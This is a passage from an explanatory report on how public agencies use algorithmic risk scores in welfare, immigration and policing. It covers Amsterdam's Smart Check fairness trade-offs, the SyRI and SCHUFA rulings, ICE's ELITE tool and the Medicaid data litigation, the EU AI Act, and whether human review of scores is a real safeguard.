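| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% | Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |

These figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, which is why the measures disagree. The city chose the measure in the last row, the false positive share, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected equal precision as too concerned with efficiency. The choice also made the disparity look smaller. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be wrongly investigated, but among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely.

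### Correcting the model

Before the model went live, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

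The team tried to fix the bias against non-Western applicants by reweighting the training data. If staff judged 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases worth investigating, a standard version of the method would count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both come to 50. It would adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. The model then learns from data in which nationality is unrelated to the staff's judgments, so features that act as proxies for nationality lose much of their influence. The city did not need to know an applicant's nationality to score a new case.

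The correction worked by the city's measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and internal tests showed the model to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in precision had grown. The city also had not tested whether the model treated parents differently. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction made this worse.

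Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised the related objection that equal treatment for migrants and for women does not guarantee equal treatment for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular district. Each added characteristic makes the group smaller, and bias is harder to detect in a smaller group.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's public record, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. If the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated, and a third made the decision. Staff could also refer applications the model had not flagged.

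The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, reversing the original model's bias.

The training data explain part of the failure. A model trained on data in which more than half the cases deserve investigation will overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap that large would arise about one time in six even with no underlying difference. The published accounts do not give margins of error.

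The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same cases. The journalists never had the individual records. They sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned only totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, though the overall pattern held.

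Project staff wanted about another year of testing, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that an algorithm with such bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The Municipality of Amsterdam's record, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at picking cases and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

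Stopping was reasonable because the model carried a risk and had brought no clear gain in accuracy. But bias remained, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city has also repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

### Who should choose the measure

In Amsterdam, officials and data scientists chose the fairness measure, and the city council learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to launch. Council member Elisabeth IJmker complained that the council was being informed rather than asked. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had more influence on the details, and its objections led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. But it opposed the whole project, arguing in March 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications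 were fraudulent, an objection that no choice of fairness measure could have answered.

Choosing which measure should prevail takes more than the technical expertise needed to calculate them. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* describes a report by the computer scientist Hilde Weerts for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts concluded that fairness methods can show how large a difference is, but not whether it is justified, which population to compare or how it affects people. The institute recommends that organisations analyse such systems with at least a lawyer, a data scientist and someone who knows the field.

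Such a team can prepare the decision, but an elected body should make it, after hearing from people whom the agency is likely to check. The team can explain the choice without statistical terms. In the example of groups A and B, the question is whether finding 43 more overpayments is worth checking 67 more people in group B who have done nothing wrong. Councillors or MPs can answer that, and voters can hold them accountable for their answer. The elected body should decide before the test results arrive, because an agency that has seen the results can pick whichever measure makes its model look best.

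The choice of measure should depend on what a check involves. If people only have to send in a payslip, equal precision is defensible, since the burden on honest people is light and selections are right equally often in each group. If a check means a suspended payment or a home visit, equal false positive rates deserve more weight, because they keep innocent people in one group from facing that harm more often than innocent people in another. Equal selection rates make most sense when the recorded base rates can't be trusted, as with arrest data, since the other two measures rely on labels that may be wrong.

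Whichever measure is chosen, the agency should publish the others too. For the advances model, the DWP already sends officials some randomly chosen low-risk requests, so it could estimate false positive rates by age and nationality. It cannot do so by sex or ethnic origin until it has better demographic data on claimants.

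## Legal authority to score people and reuse their data

An agency needs legal power to score people, so a ranking that treats every group fairly can still be unlawful. Most of the records behind a score come from people who provided them for another reason, such as claiming a benefit or seeing a doctor. Courts therefore ask whether a law allows the agency to combine the records and use them to score people, and whether this new use fits the purpose for which the data was first collected.

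### Legal basis and purpose limitation

Ruth reports her wages so that the benefit agency can work out her payment, and she expects it to check them. Suppose its analysts also want her household's water use, which might reveal that more people live there than she declared. The water company keeps those figures to bill her. It needs authority to release them, and the agency needs authority to obtain them, link them to her claim and let them raise her score. A general power to "prevent fraud" might cover all of these steps or none of them. In 2005, Dutch officials launched a project that used water consumption to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities.

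Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a public body that uses personal data for an official task needs a basis for that task in EU or national law. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle forbids reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A legislature can allow such reuse, including data sharing between agencies, but only through a law that is necessary and proportionate to protect an interest such as public security or tax collection.

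American law is looser. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's records without consent, but it has many exceptions, including one for law enforcement. It also protects only citizens and permanent residents.

In Europe, a scoring law must also satisfy Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A court first asks whether the system interferes with private life, as linking someone's files nearly always does. If it does, the interference must serve a legitimate aim and have a basis in law clear enough for people to foresee its effects. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing need, is proportionate, and could not be replaced by something less intrusive.

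### What SyRI linked

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) is the best-known application of this test to a scoring system. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch system for finding benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Parliament had given it an explicit legal basis by amending a statute in 2014.

Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax office, would ask the social affairs minister to run a project. They could supply up to 17 categories of data, including work, fines, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. A separate foundation linked the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran the result through a risk model. It then decoded the flagged cases and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which ones deserved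 a "risk report". A report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

The State explained in court that the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged cases that reached a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 10 (all the numbers here are invented). A man gets 6 points because he receives social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance as a married one, and 5 points because he has several lock-up garages. His total is 11, so the model flags him. If he has just divorced and one office has not updated his file, the first indicator is a mistake and he should have only 5 points. But he cannot point this out, because he does not know that the report exists, which indicators counted or what the cut-off was.

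### Why verifiability decided the case

The court accepted much of the State's argument. It agreed that fraud undermines support for social security and that the government should use new technology to fight fraud. The claimants did not contest the State's figures, which included €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The court also found the law's purposes specific enough. It rejected the claim that officials could collect data at random, because the law listed the permitted categories. However, the judges found it hard to think of any personal data that the list left out.

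The court found SyRI disproportionate. The claimants described it as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the State described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court could not verify either account because the State refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. Based on ministers' statements to parliament, the court accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

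This secrecy mattered because most of the other safeguards depended on someone being able to check the model. Officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would make links based on low income or a migration background. Without the indicators, nobody could judge whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. People outside the participating bodies also couldn't assess whether a project needed so much data. Each body vetted only its own files, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The court concluded that the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and struck down the provisions on SyRI. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

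The SyRI ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It left open whether the law was clear enough for people to foresee its effects, and whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR. It also suggested that further legal safeguards might compensate for a lack of insight into the model, which leaves room for a confidential check by an independent body.

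The court was also lenient about effectiveness. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced little, but the judges held that the State did not have to prove in advance that the system worked. That seems too lenient, because a court can't easily weigh an intrusion against its benefits without some evidence of the benefits. The State could have provided that evidence by checking a random control sample.

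### Passenger data and models that change themselves

The EU Court of Justice addressed self-learning systems more directly in a 2022 case about air travel. Under the EU's passenger-data directive, airlines send booking details to a national police unit. The unit compares them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", patterns meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff then review each match. The court noted that they rejected at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019, so the precision of the automated step was at most about 17%.

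The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive on passenger data but read it narrowly. Under its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a country may not process the data of passengers on flights within the EU unless there is a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable. The judgment allows some exceptions for selected routes. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, the police units may compare the data only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert.

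The court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. The court was also concerned that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, the passenger may have no effective way to challenge it in court.

How much machine learning this allows is disputable. Analysts can fit a model to old cases, review the weights and then freeze them until the next review, as the French family-benefits branch does. Such a model does not change itself, so it would satisfy the first point. A frozen neural network would also satisfy it, but would conflict with the second if its makers could not explain its matches. The ruling interprets a single directive, so it does not automatically bind a benefits office. But its reasoning about remedies relies on a right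 that applies across EU law, and other claimants will probably use that reasoning.

### ELITE, a map of people to arrest

US immigration officers use a tool called Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), which relies heavily on reused data. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026, reported that the data company Palantir was developing it for ICE. The tool maps potential deportation targets, provides a dossier on each person and gives their address a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other sources.

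Unlike ICE's older detention tool, ELITE scores an address rather than a person. The score still affects whom officers approach, because they can use the map to choose an area. Testifying under oath in an Oregon case, an ICE officer compared the tool to an online map and said officers would rather go where targets are concentrated than to a single house with a 10% likelihood.

A hypothetical example shows how this can affect other residents. One district has 40 targets at different addresses, each with a score of 30, and another has 10 targets, each with a score of 90. If the scores accurately give the percentage chance of finding each target, officers can expect to find 12 people in the first district and 9 in the second. An office that wants the most arrests will choose the first district, where officers can expect to visit 28 addresses without finding the target, compared with one in the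 second.

The evidence about ELITE varies in strength.

| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| ELITE maps targets, opens dossiers and scores addresses | A user guide and other internal ICE material |
| Some addresses come from HHS | The same material |
| Officers use it to choose areas with many targets | Sworn testimony, supported by the internal material |
| ICE gave Palantir Medicaid data that it should not have had | Court filings from July 2026 |
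| Medicaid records in ELITE have led to arrests | Alleged by critics |

404 Media later released a version of the ELITE user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. The reported description of the guide names the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs many programmes, but does not name Medicaid. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that HHS includes Medicaid and presented the tool as the first evidence that its earlier warnings about Medicaid data had come true. That inference is reasonable, but it does not link any particular record to an arrest. Bove (2026), in *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data*, reported that neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responded to questions about how officers use ELITE.

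### The Medicaid litigation

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. People without legal status appear in its records partly because it pays hospitals for some of their emergency care. In July 2025 its federal administrator, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), agreed to give ICE access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. A group of states, eventually 22, sued, alleging that CMS had already secretly transferred data in June.

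In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing of those states' data because the agencies had abandoned ICE's longstanding policy of not using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement without a reasoned decision. States, doctors and patients had relied on that policy. The ruling did not depend on the sharing being unlawful in itself.

After the agencies put their reasons in writing, Judge Chhabria allowed part of the data-sharing plan in December. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) relied on a statute that requires other agencies to give DHS, on request, any information on the "identity and location of aliens". Chhabria found the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but good enough under a highly deferential standard. CMS could share six items, but only for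 people living in the country unlawfully: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID.

The judge blocked everything else because the agencies could not explain what other data they wanted or why. The government told him that the policy covered only non-citizens but later wrote that it might also cover citizens. The order protects only the states that sued. Bangor Daily News (2026) reported that the order placed no limits on data from the other 28 states.

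Another condition barred CMS from sharing the permitted data if it could not separate them from other people's records. Bove quotes an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation, which warned that CMS could not isolate people who were in the country unlawfully if its data were similar to those available to researchers.

In January 2026 CMS sent ICE far more data than the order allowed. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that one dataset on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens, and that another, sent on 7 January, covered millions of people, some of them in the country legally. The states asked the court to enforce its order. On 30 April the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data, according to *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026). In late May Chhabria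 ordered a temporary pause.

In July the government admitted that CMS had accidentally sent the larger dataset again. ICE deleted it, and an official stated that nobody had used that copy for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January version. The official conceded that ICE could not easily be sure it had found every copy. Filings also show that ICE had shared the data with Palantir over a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir said it had deleted the dataset, according to an updated version of the NPR report. The filings do not show whether anyone had loaded it into ELITE.

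On 3 September 2026 Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas, Becker's reports in *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The government wanted data on nearly everyone without permanent status, but he did not see why lawful residence had to be permanent to count. He was also sceptical about sharing data on people with temporary protection from deportation and people who came as children and have permission to stay. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he ordered the two sides to agree on the proper scope of the injunction.

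Other cases concern a wider set of records. In an April 2026 complaint, the National Health Law Program (2026) alleged that the health agencies had still not disclosed everything they had given or would give ICE. A New York judge refused to block a broader HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. The judge found that the non-profits challenging the plan had not shown irreparable harm, but that finding does not establish that the plan is lawful.

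### Whether a broad statute is enough

Agencies have good reasons to share data. A benefits office that can see tax records can correct a payment without asking the claimant for payslips again. ICE argued that non-citizens have little claim to keep their addresses from it because they must generally report them to DHS anyway. More accurate addresses could also spare people a visit meant for a former tenant.

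One argument against reusing data for enforcement is that people may stop giving the state information it needs for other purposes. State officials and healthcare providers told the court that immigrants were leaving Medicaid and avoiding care. The witnesses had an interest in the case, but Judge Chhabria accepted that the vague parts of the policy would cause irreparable harm. The Hague judges likewise thought it plausible that weak privacy protection would discourage people from providing data.

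The American statute is clear enough to authorise the transfer of an address. It does not mention combining that address with other sources, scoring it or putting it on a map for officers to choose from. Chhabria was not asked to decide whether those steps are lawful, so his order does not approve ELITE.

The American statute would almost certainly fail the test that The Hague court applied. The SyRI law listed the permitted data, limited how long officials could keep them, imposed confidentiality and required coding of names, and the court still found it inadequate. The American statute contains none of these protections. It survived because Chhabria applied a different test, based on whether Congress had authorised the transfer and whether the agencies had explained themselves.

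A statute this broad leaves the hard choices to agencies instead of the legislature. Congress did not decide that hospital patients' addresses should help officers choose a neighbourhood, and the public learned of the practice through leaks and lawsuits. A better law would name the datasets, the people covered and the permitted uses, including scoring. It would also require someone independent to confirm that the agency can separate the records before it sends them. That check might have prevented the January transfers.

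### What the EU AI Act requires before use

Courts usually examine a system after it has affected people. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before an agency starts using a system.

The EU AI Act bans a few uses outright, including using only profiling or personality traits to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Police may therefore use software to analyse evidence about a suspect, but they may not identify suspects by scoring residents only on age, address and family. Because benefit fraud is often a crime, a model that predicts fraud from a claimant's profile may be more likely to fall under the ban than one that predicts overpayments.

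Other uses are "high-risk", meaning they are lawful under certain conditions. They include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. They also include risk assessments of people who enter or want to enter the EU, and several police uses. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design it for human oversight.

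Under the EU AI Act, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The body must send the results to a regulator and register its use of the system in an EU database, but entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation.

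Amendments in 2026 delayed most of these duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, including the one on predicting crime from profiling alone |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

An existing system has to comply before 2030 if its design changes significantly after the duties start. But an agency that introduces a model shortly before December 2027 could use it for more than two years before the Act requires an impact assessment. The GDPR's rules on impact assessments apply in the meantime.

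These duties may not apply to some rankings. An agency can argue that a model for choosing whom to check does not assess eligibility, much as the French fund argues that its score is not a decision. Claimants can reply that the check is the first step towards reclaiming money. The Act's preamble excludes administrative work by tax and customs authorities from the policing category, so a model for choosing tax audits would probably not be high-risk. A points system that uses only rules written by people may not count as AI, even though it can do the same harm as a trained model.

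### The American rules and the public inventory

The US has no equivalent statute. Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. It also lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement.

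Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data quality and possible effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train staff, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using systems that did not comply.

The memorandum has wide exemptions. It does not cover national security systems, and small pilots can avoid the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, so the agency can in effect exempt itself. The words "principal basis" could also exclude some systems. ICE could argue that the principal basis for an arrest is the person's immigration status, and that an address score only helps officers plan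 their day. The memorandum also does not cover state and local systems, such as Allegheny County's child-welfare score.

Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The DHS inventory for 2025, released in January 2026, lists ICE's use of Palantir's AI to sort and summarise tips from the public. Entries describe a tool's purpose, its stage of development and whether the agency considers it high-impact. Journalists and members of Congress can use them to find systems worth asking about, but the entries are not designed to report error rates, such as how often officers sent to a high-scoring address find that it is the wrong one.

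## When human review is a real safeguard

Agencies that rank people often answer criticism by saying that a person always decides. The DWP said so about the AI model it is testing for Universal Credit reviews, and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, says the same about its immigration enforcement tools. The EU AI Act and the White House memorandum both require human oversight. Reviewers can stop bad recommendations, but how often they do depends on the conditions they work under.

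### What the defence takes for granted

Suppose a model recommends suspending Ruth's payments, and a caseworker must accept or reject the recommendation. He needs enough time to check it. If he has 60 recommendations to review in a seven-hour day, he can spend seven minutes on each, which isn't enough to compare six months of payslips with her declarations. He also needs the evidence and some idea of why the model flagged her. Reviewers in the Dutch childcare-benefits case received high-risk files with no reasons attached.

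A reviewer may also see a mistake and lack the authority to fix it. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, a border system that holds watch lists rather than scores. Under the previous system, a dedicated team had corrected inaccurate records in real time. Helios users could not amend records themselves and had to rely on whoever owned the source data. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reports in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) that people were wrongly detained for extra checks because of inaccurate information.

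The caseworker also needs an incentive to disagree. If he rejects the recommendation and Ruth turns out to have committed fraud, his manager can trace the mistake to him, but Ruth may be the only person who complains if he wrongly accepts it. He also has to review the case before her payments stop, because a later review can restore the money but cannot undo a month of missed rent.

Data protection law contains a similar test. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), a complaint by a campaign group, cites European guidance under which human involvement counts only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. It also describes a 2023 Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling against Uber, which had ended drivers' work over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its risk team investigated the fraud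 signals. The court found this review largely symbolic because the team had not examined all the relevant information and the drivers could not give their side. Uber had also not shown that the reviewers had the necessary knowledge or training.

### When producing a score is itself a decision

Even a careful reviewer offers little protection if a score has already determined the outcome. The CJEU considered this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as *SCHUFA*. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

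Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a "decision", it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the third condition, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role, so producing it was itself an automated decision, even though a bank made the final choice.

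The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacked the information. Under the ruling, national law can still authorise such scoring if it contains suitable safeguards, including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision.

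The court relied on the German court's description of how heavily banks weigh the scores (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023). In another case, evidence that lenders often approve people with low scores could lead to a different result.

### Scores that only start an investigation

*SCHUFA* concerned loans, so it is debatable how it applies to a score that only triggers an investigation. In the example with 1,000 claimants, the agency checks everyone above the threshold, so selection depends entirely on the score. That is an even closer link than the one between SCHUFA's scores and loan refusals. Selection also looks like a "decision" in the court's broad sense, and the ranking is automatic.

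The third condition is harder to meet. A letter asking for payslips probably does not affect Ruth significantly enough to meet it, while a suspended payment or detention almost certainly would. A home visit falls in between. The same score could therefore count as an automated decision at one agency but not at another, depending on what each agency does with people who score above the threshold.

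An agency can reply that the score does not determine the enforcement decision, which is what matters. In the example, 90 of the 150 people selected had no serious overpayment, so a high score falls well short of almost always leading to a repayment order. The court's concern about a gap also carries less weight here, since an agency that both scores and decides has all the information.

Claimants have a good textual counterargument. The GDPR's preamble says that legislatures may authorise automated decisions for purposes that include monitoring fraud and tax evasion. It would be odd to mention monitoring if scores used for it could never count as decisions. The French family-benefits case may settle the question.

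### Whether officials defer to a score

Many critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system more than it deserves. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three Dutch experiments. Participants considered a hypothetical staffing decision in a school and received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt the prediction. The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group.

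| Experiment | Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More adherence when the advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No evidence | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No evidence | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

These results come from comparing an algorithm's advice with a human expert's, so people could have deferred too much to both. They do not show that officials ignore algorithms. In the second experiment, stereotypes also affected how people used the expert's advice, so replacing the algorithm with a person would not have solved the problem. The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made them more alert to discrimination. That may well be right, and if so, the reassuring result might not last. The participants also had no backlog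 to clear or manager to satisfy.

Better evidence about real work comes from Allegheny County, where child-protection hotline staff see a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report. For a time, a technical error made the system show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this error to study whether staff could tell when a score was wrong.

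De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated families with a displayed score of 19 equally often, whether the correct score was 19 or 11. The tool still influenced them, since their decisions changed after the county introduced it.

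The faulty inputs concerned families' past contact with child welfare services. According to the summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, staff could look up the correct history in the county's data systems, so they had both the information and the authority that review requires. They also handled reports with low scores, whereas a benefits caseworker usually sees only the people a model selected and cannot notice whom it missed.

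### Why the override rate is not enough

The share of recommendations that staff reject, which agencies sometimes cite as proof of independent judgment, is weak evidence of it unless someone knows which recommendations were wrong. Suppose a model recommends suspending payments to 100 people, 40 of whom have a serious overpayment. A caseworker who reads the files carefully and one who rejects cases at random could each reject 30 recommendations.

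| Reviewer | Recommendations rejected | Suspended, with an overpayment | Suspended, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Careful | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Random | 30 | 28 | 42 |

Both caseworkers have an override rate of 30%. The careful one spares 30 people a wrongful suspension and lets no serious overpayments through, but still leaves 30 others wrongly without money. The one who overrides at random spares 18 people and lets 12 serious overpayments through.

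The effect of human review also depends on which recommendations staff override. Hausman found that ICE officers were far more willing to override a recommendation to release someone than one to detain, so human review there mostly made outcomes harsher. In Allegheny County, staff made outcomes more equal. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of their decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) and found a 9% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation. Under the algorithm alone, the gap would have been 20%. The effect on accuracy was less clear.

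### How IPIC presents its recommendations

The design of a screen can make it easier or harder for a reviewer to disagree with a recommendation. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) searches immigration records and recommends people for enforcement steps, in order of priority. It uses fixed rules rather than a model trained on past cases. Privacy International reconstructed how the tool works from redacted manuals and other documents.

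IPIC's six known sets of rules cover preparing people for removal, unsuccessful applicants for post-Brexit residence status, and reporting to the Home Office by digital means. They also cover people who report in person, people who have absconded, and sharing details with other public bodies, which may then charge for healthcare or stop benefits. The Home Office says that IPIC only helps staff decide which cases to progress. But it told an inspector that the steps for people who report in person included detaining them when they attend, and a recommendation to consider detention does more than prioritise cases.

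Officials can accept a recommendation, reject it or, in most cases, put it on hold. The manuals treat the first two responses differently.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | None required | A reason from a menu, with an optional comment |
| Time to change the response, under at least four sets of rules | 5 days | 20 days |

Privacy International argues that these differences encourage officials to approve recommendations without much scrutiny. According to the Home Office's manuals, rejections are recorded to help find faults in the rules or the data, which is a sensible purpose. But when an official wrongly accepts a recommendation, there is no explanation to examine later. The time limits may also have an innocent purpose, since a long waiting period would delay steps that officials had properly approved. Even so, officials have less time to reverse a decision to detain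 someone than a decision to leave someone alone.

A Home Office evaluation noted that staff accepted more recommendations than under earlier systems. This could mean the recommendations were better or staff examined them less closely. To find out which, the department could have a second official review a sample of the accepted cases without seeing IPIC's recommendations. Requiring a reason for every acceptance would help less, because busy officials can paste in standard text.

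The manuals also tell staff to consult the main case databases, but not how to weigh what they find. This is a serious omission in detention cases, where officials must consider how long removal will take, any danger to the public and the person's vulnerabilities. The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that accepting one has no effect until staff enter the step in another system.

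### A reviewer without the power to say no

The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office used in its quarterly reviews of people on immigration bail who wore GPS ankle tags. The tool calculated a harm score, which set the minimum time a person had to wear the tag. After that, it recommended either keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner. It could not recommend ending the tracking, much as ICE's tool lost the option to recommend release. According to Privacy International, caseworkers could not shorten the minimum period even if they thought the harm score was too high.

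The Home Office says it used the tool in every case between May and August 2023. It carried out 1,768 reviews in that period and ended tracking in about 16 of them (0.9%). This low rate is consistent with the claim that officials had little real choice, but without figures for manual reviews, it is unclear how much the tool was to blame. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved work. But a letter it sent in May 2024 referred to a recommendation from an automated tool.

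### The complaint to the regulator

In its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 18 August 2025, Privacy International argues that the human review is too weak to take the tools outside the restriction on automated decisions. It also argues that the Home Office failed to tell people properly how it used their data. The group asks the ICO to stop the processing or, failing that, to make the Home Office comply with the law.

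The regulator, the ICO, had considered IPIC before, in a freedom of information ruling in November 2024. It allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of its documents and stated that IPIC was neither an automated decision-making tool nor a form of profiling, although the Home Office's own impact assessment had accepted that it did involve profiling. The ruling was about disclosure, so it does not decide whether the human review is adequate under data protection law.

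It is unclear whether the ICO has since ruled on the 2025 complaint. *SCHUFA* does not bind the ICO because the judgment came after the UK left the EU, and Parliament has also changed the UK's rules on automated decisions. The ICO consulted on draft guidance about such decisions until 29 May 2026 (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*). In October 2026, Chiusi's report for the Open Rights Group, *Automated Discrimination*, still listed IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is trialling or using.

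### Showing or hiding the score

The DWP hides the score from the official who reviews a request for a benefit advance, which makes the official's finding a better test of the model. But an official who knows that the queue contains only flagged cases still has a reason to suspect the claimant. An agency can reduce that suspicion by adding enough randomly chosen, unflagged cases to the queue.

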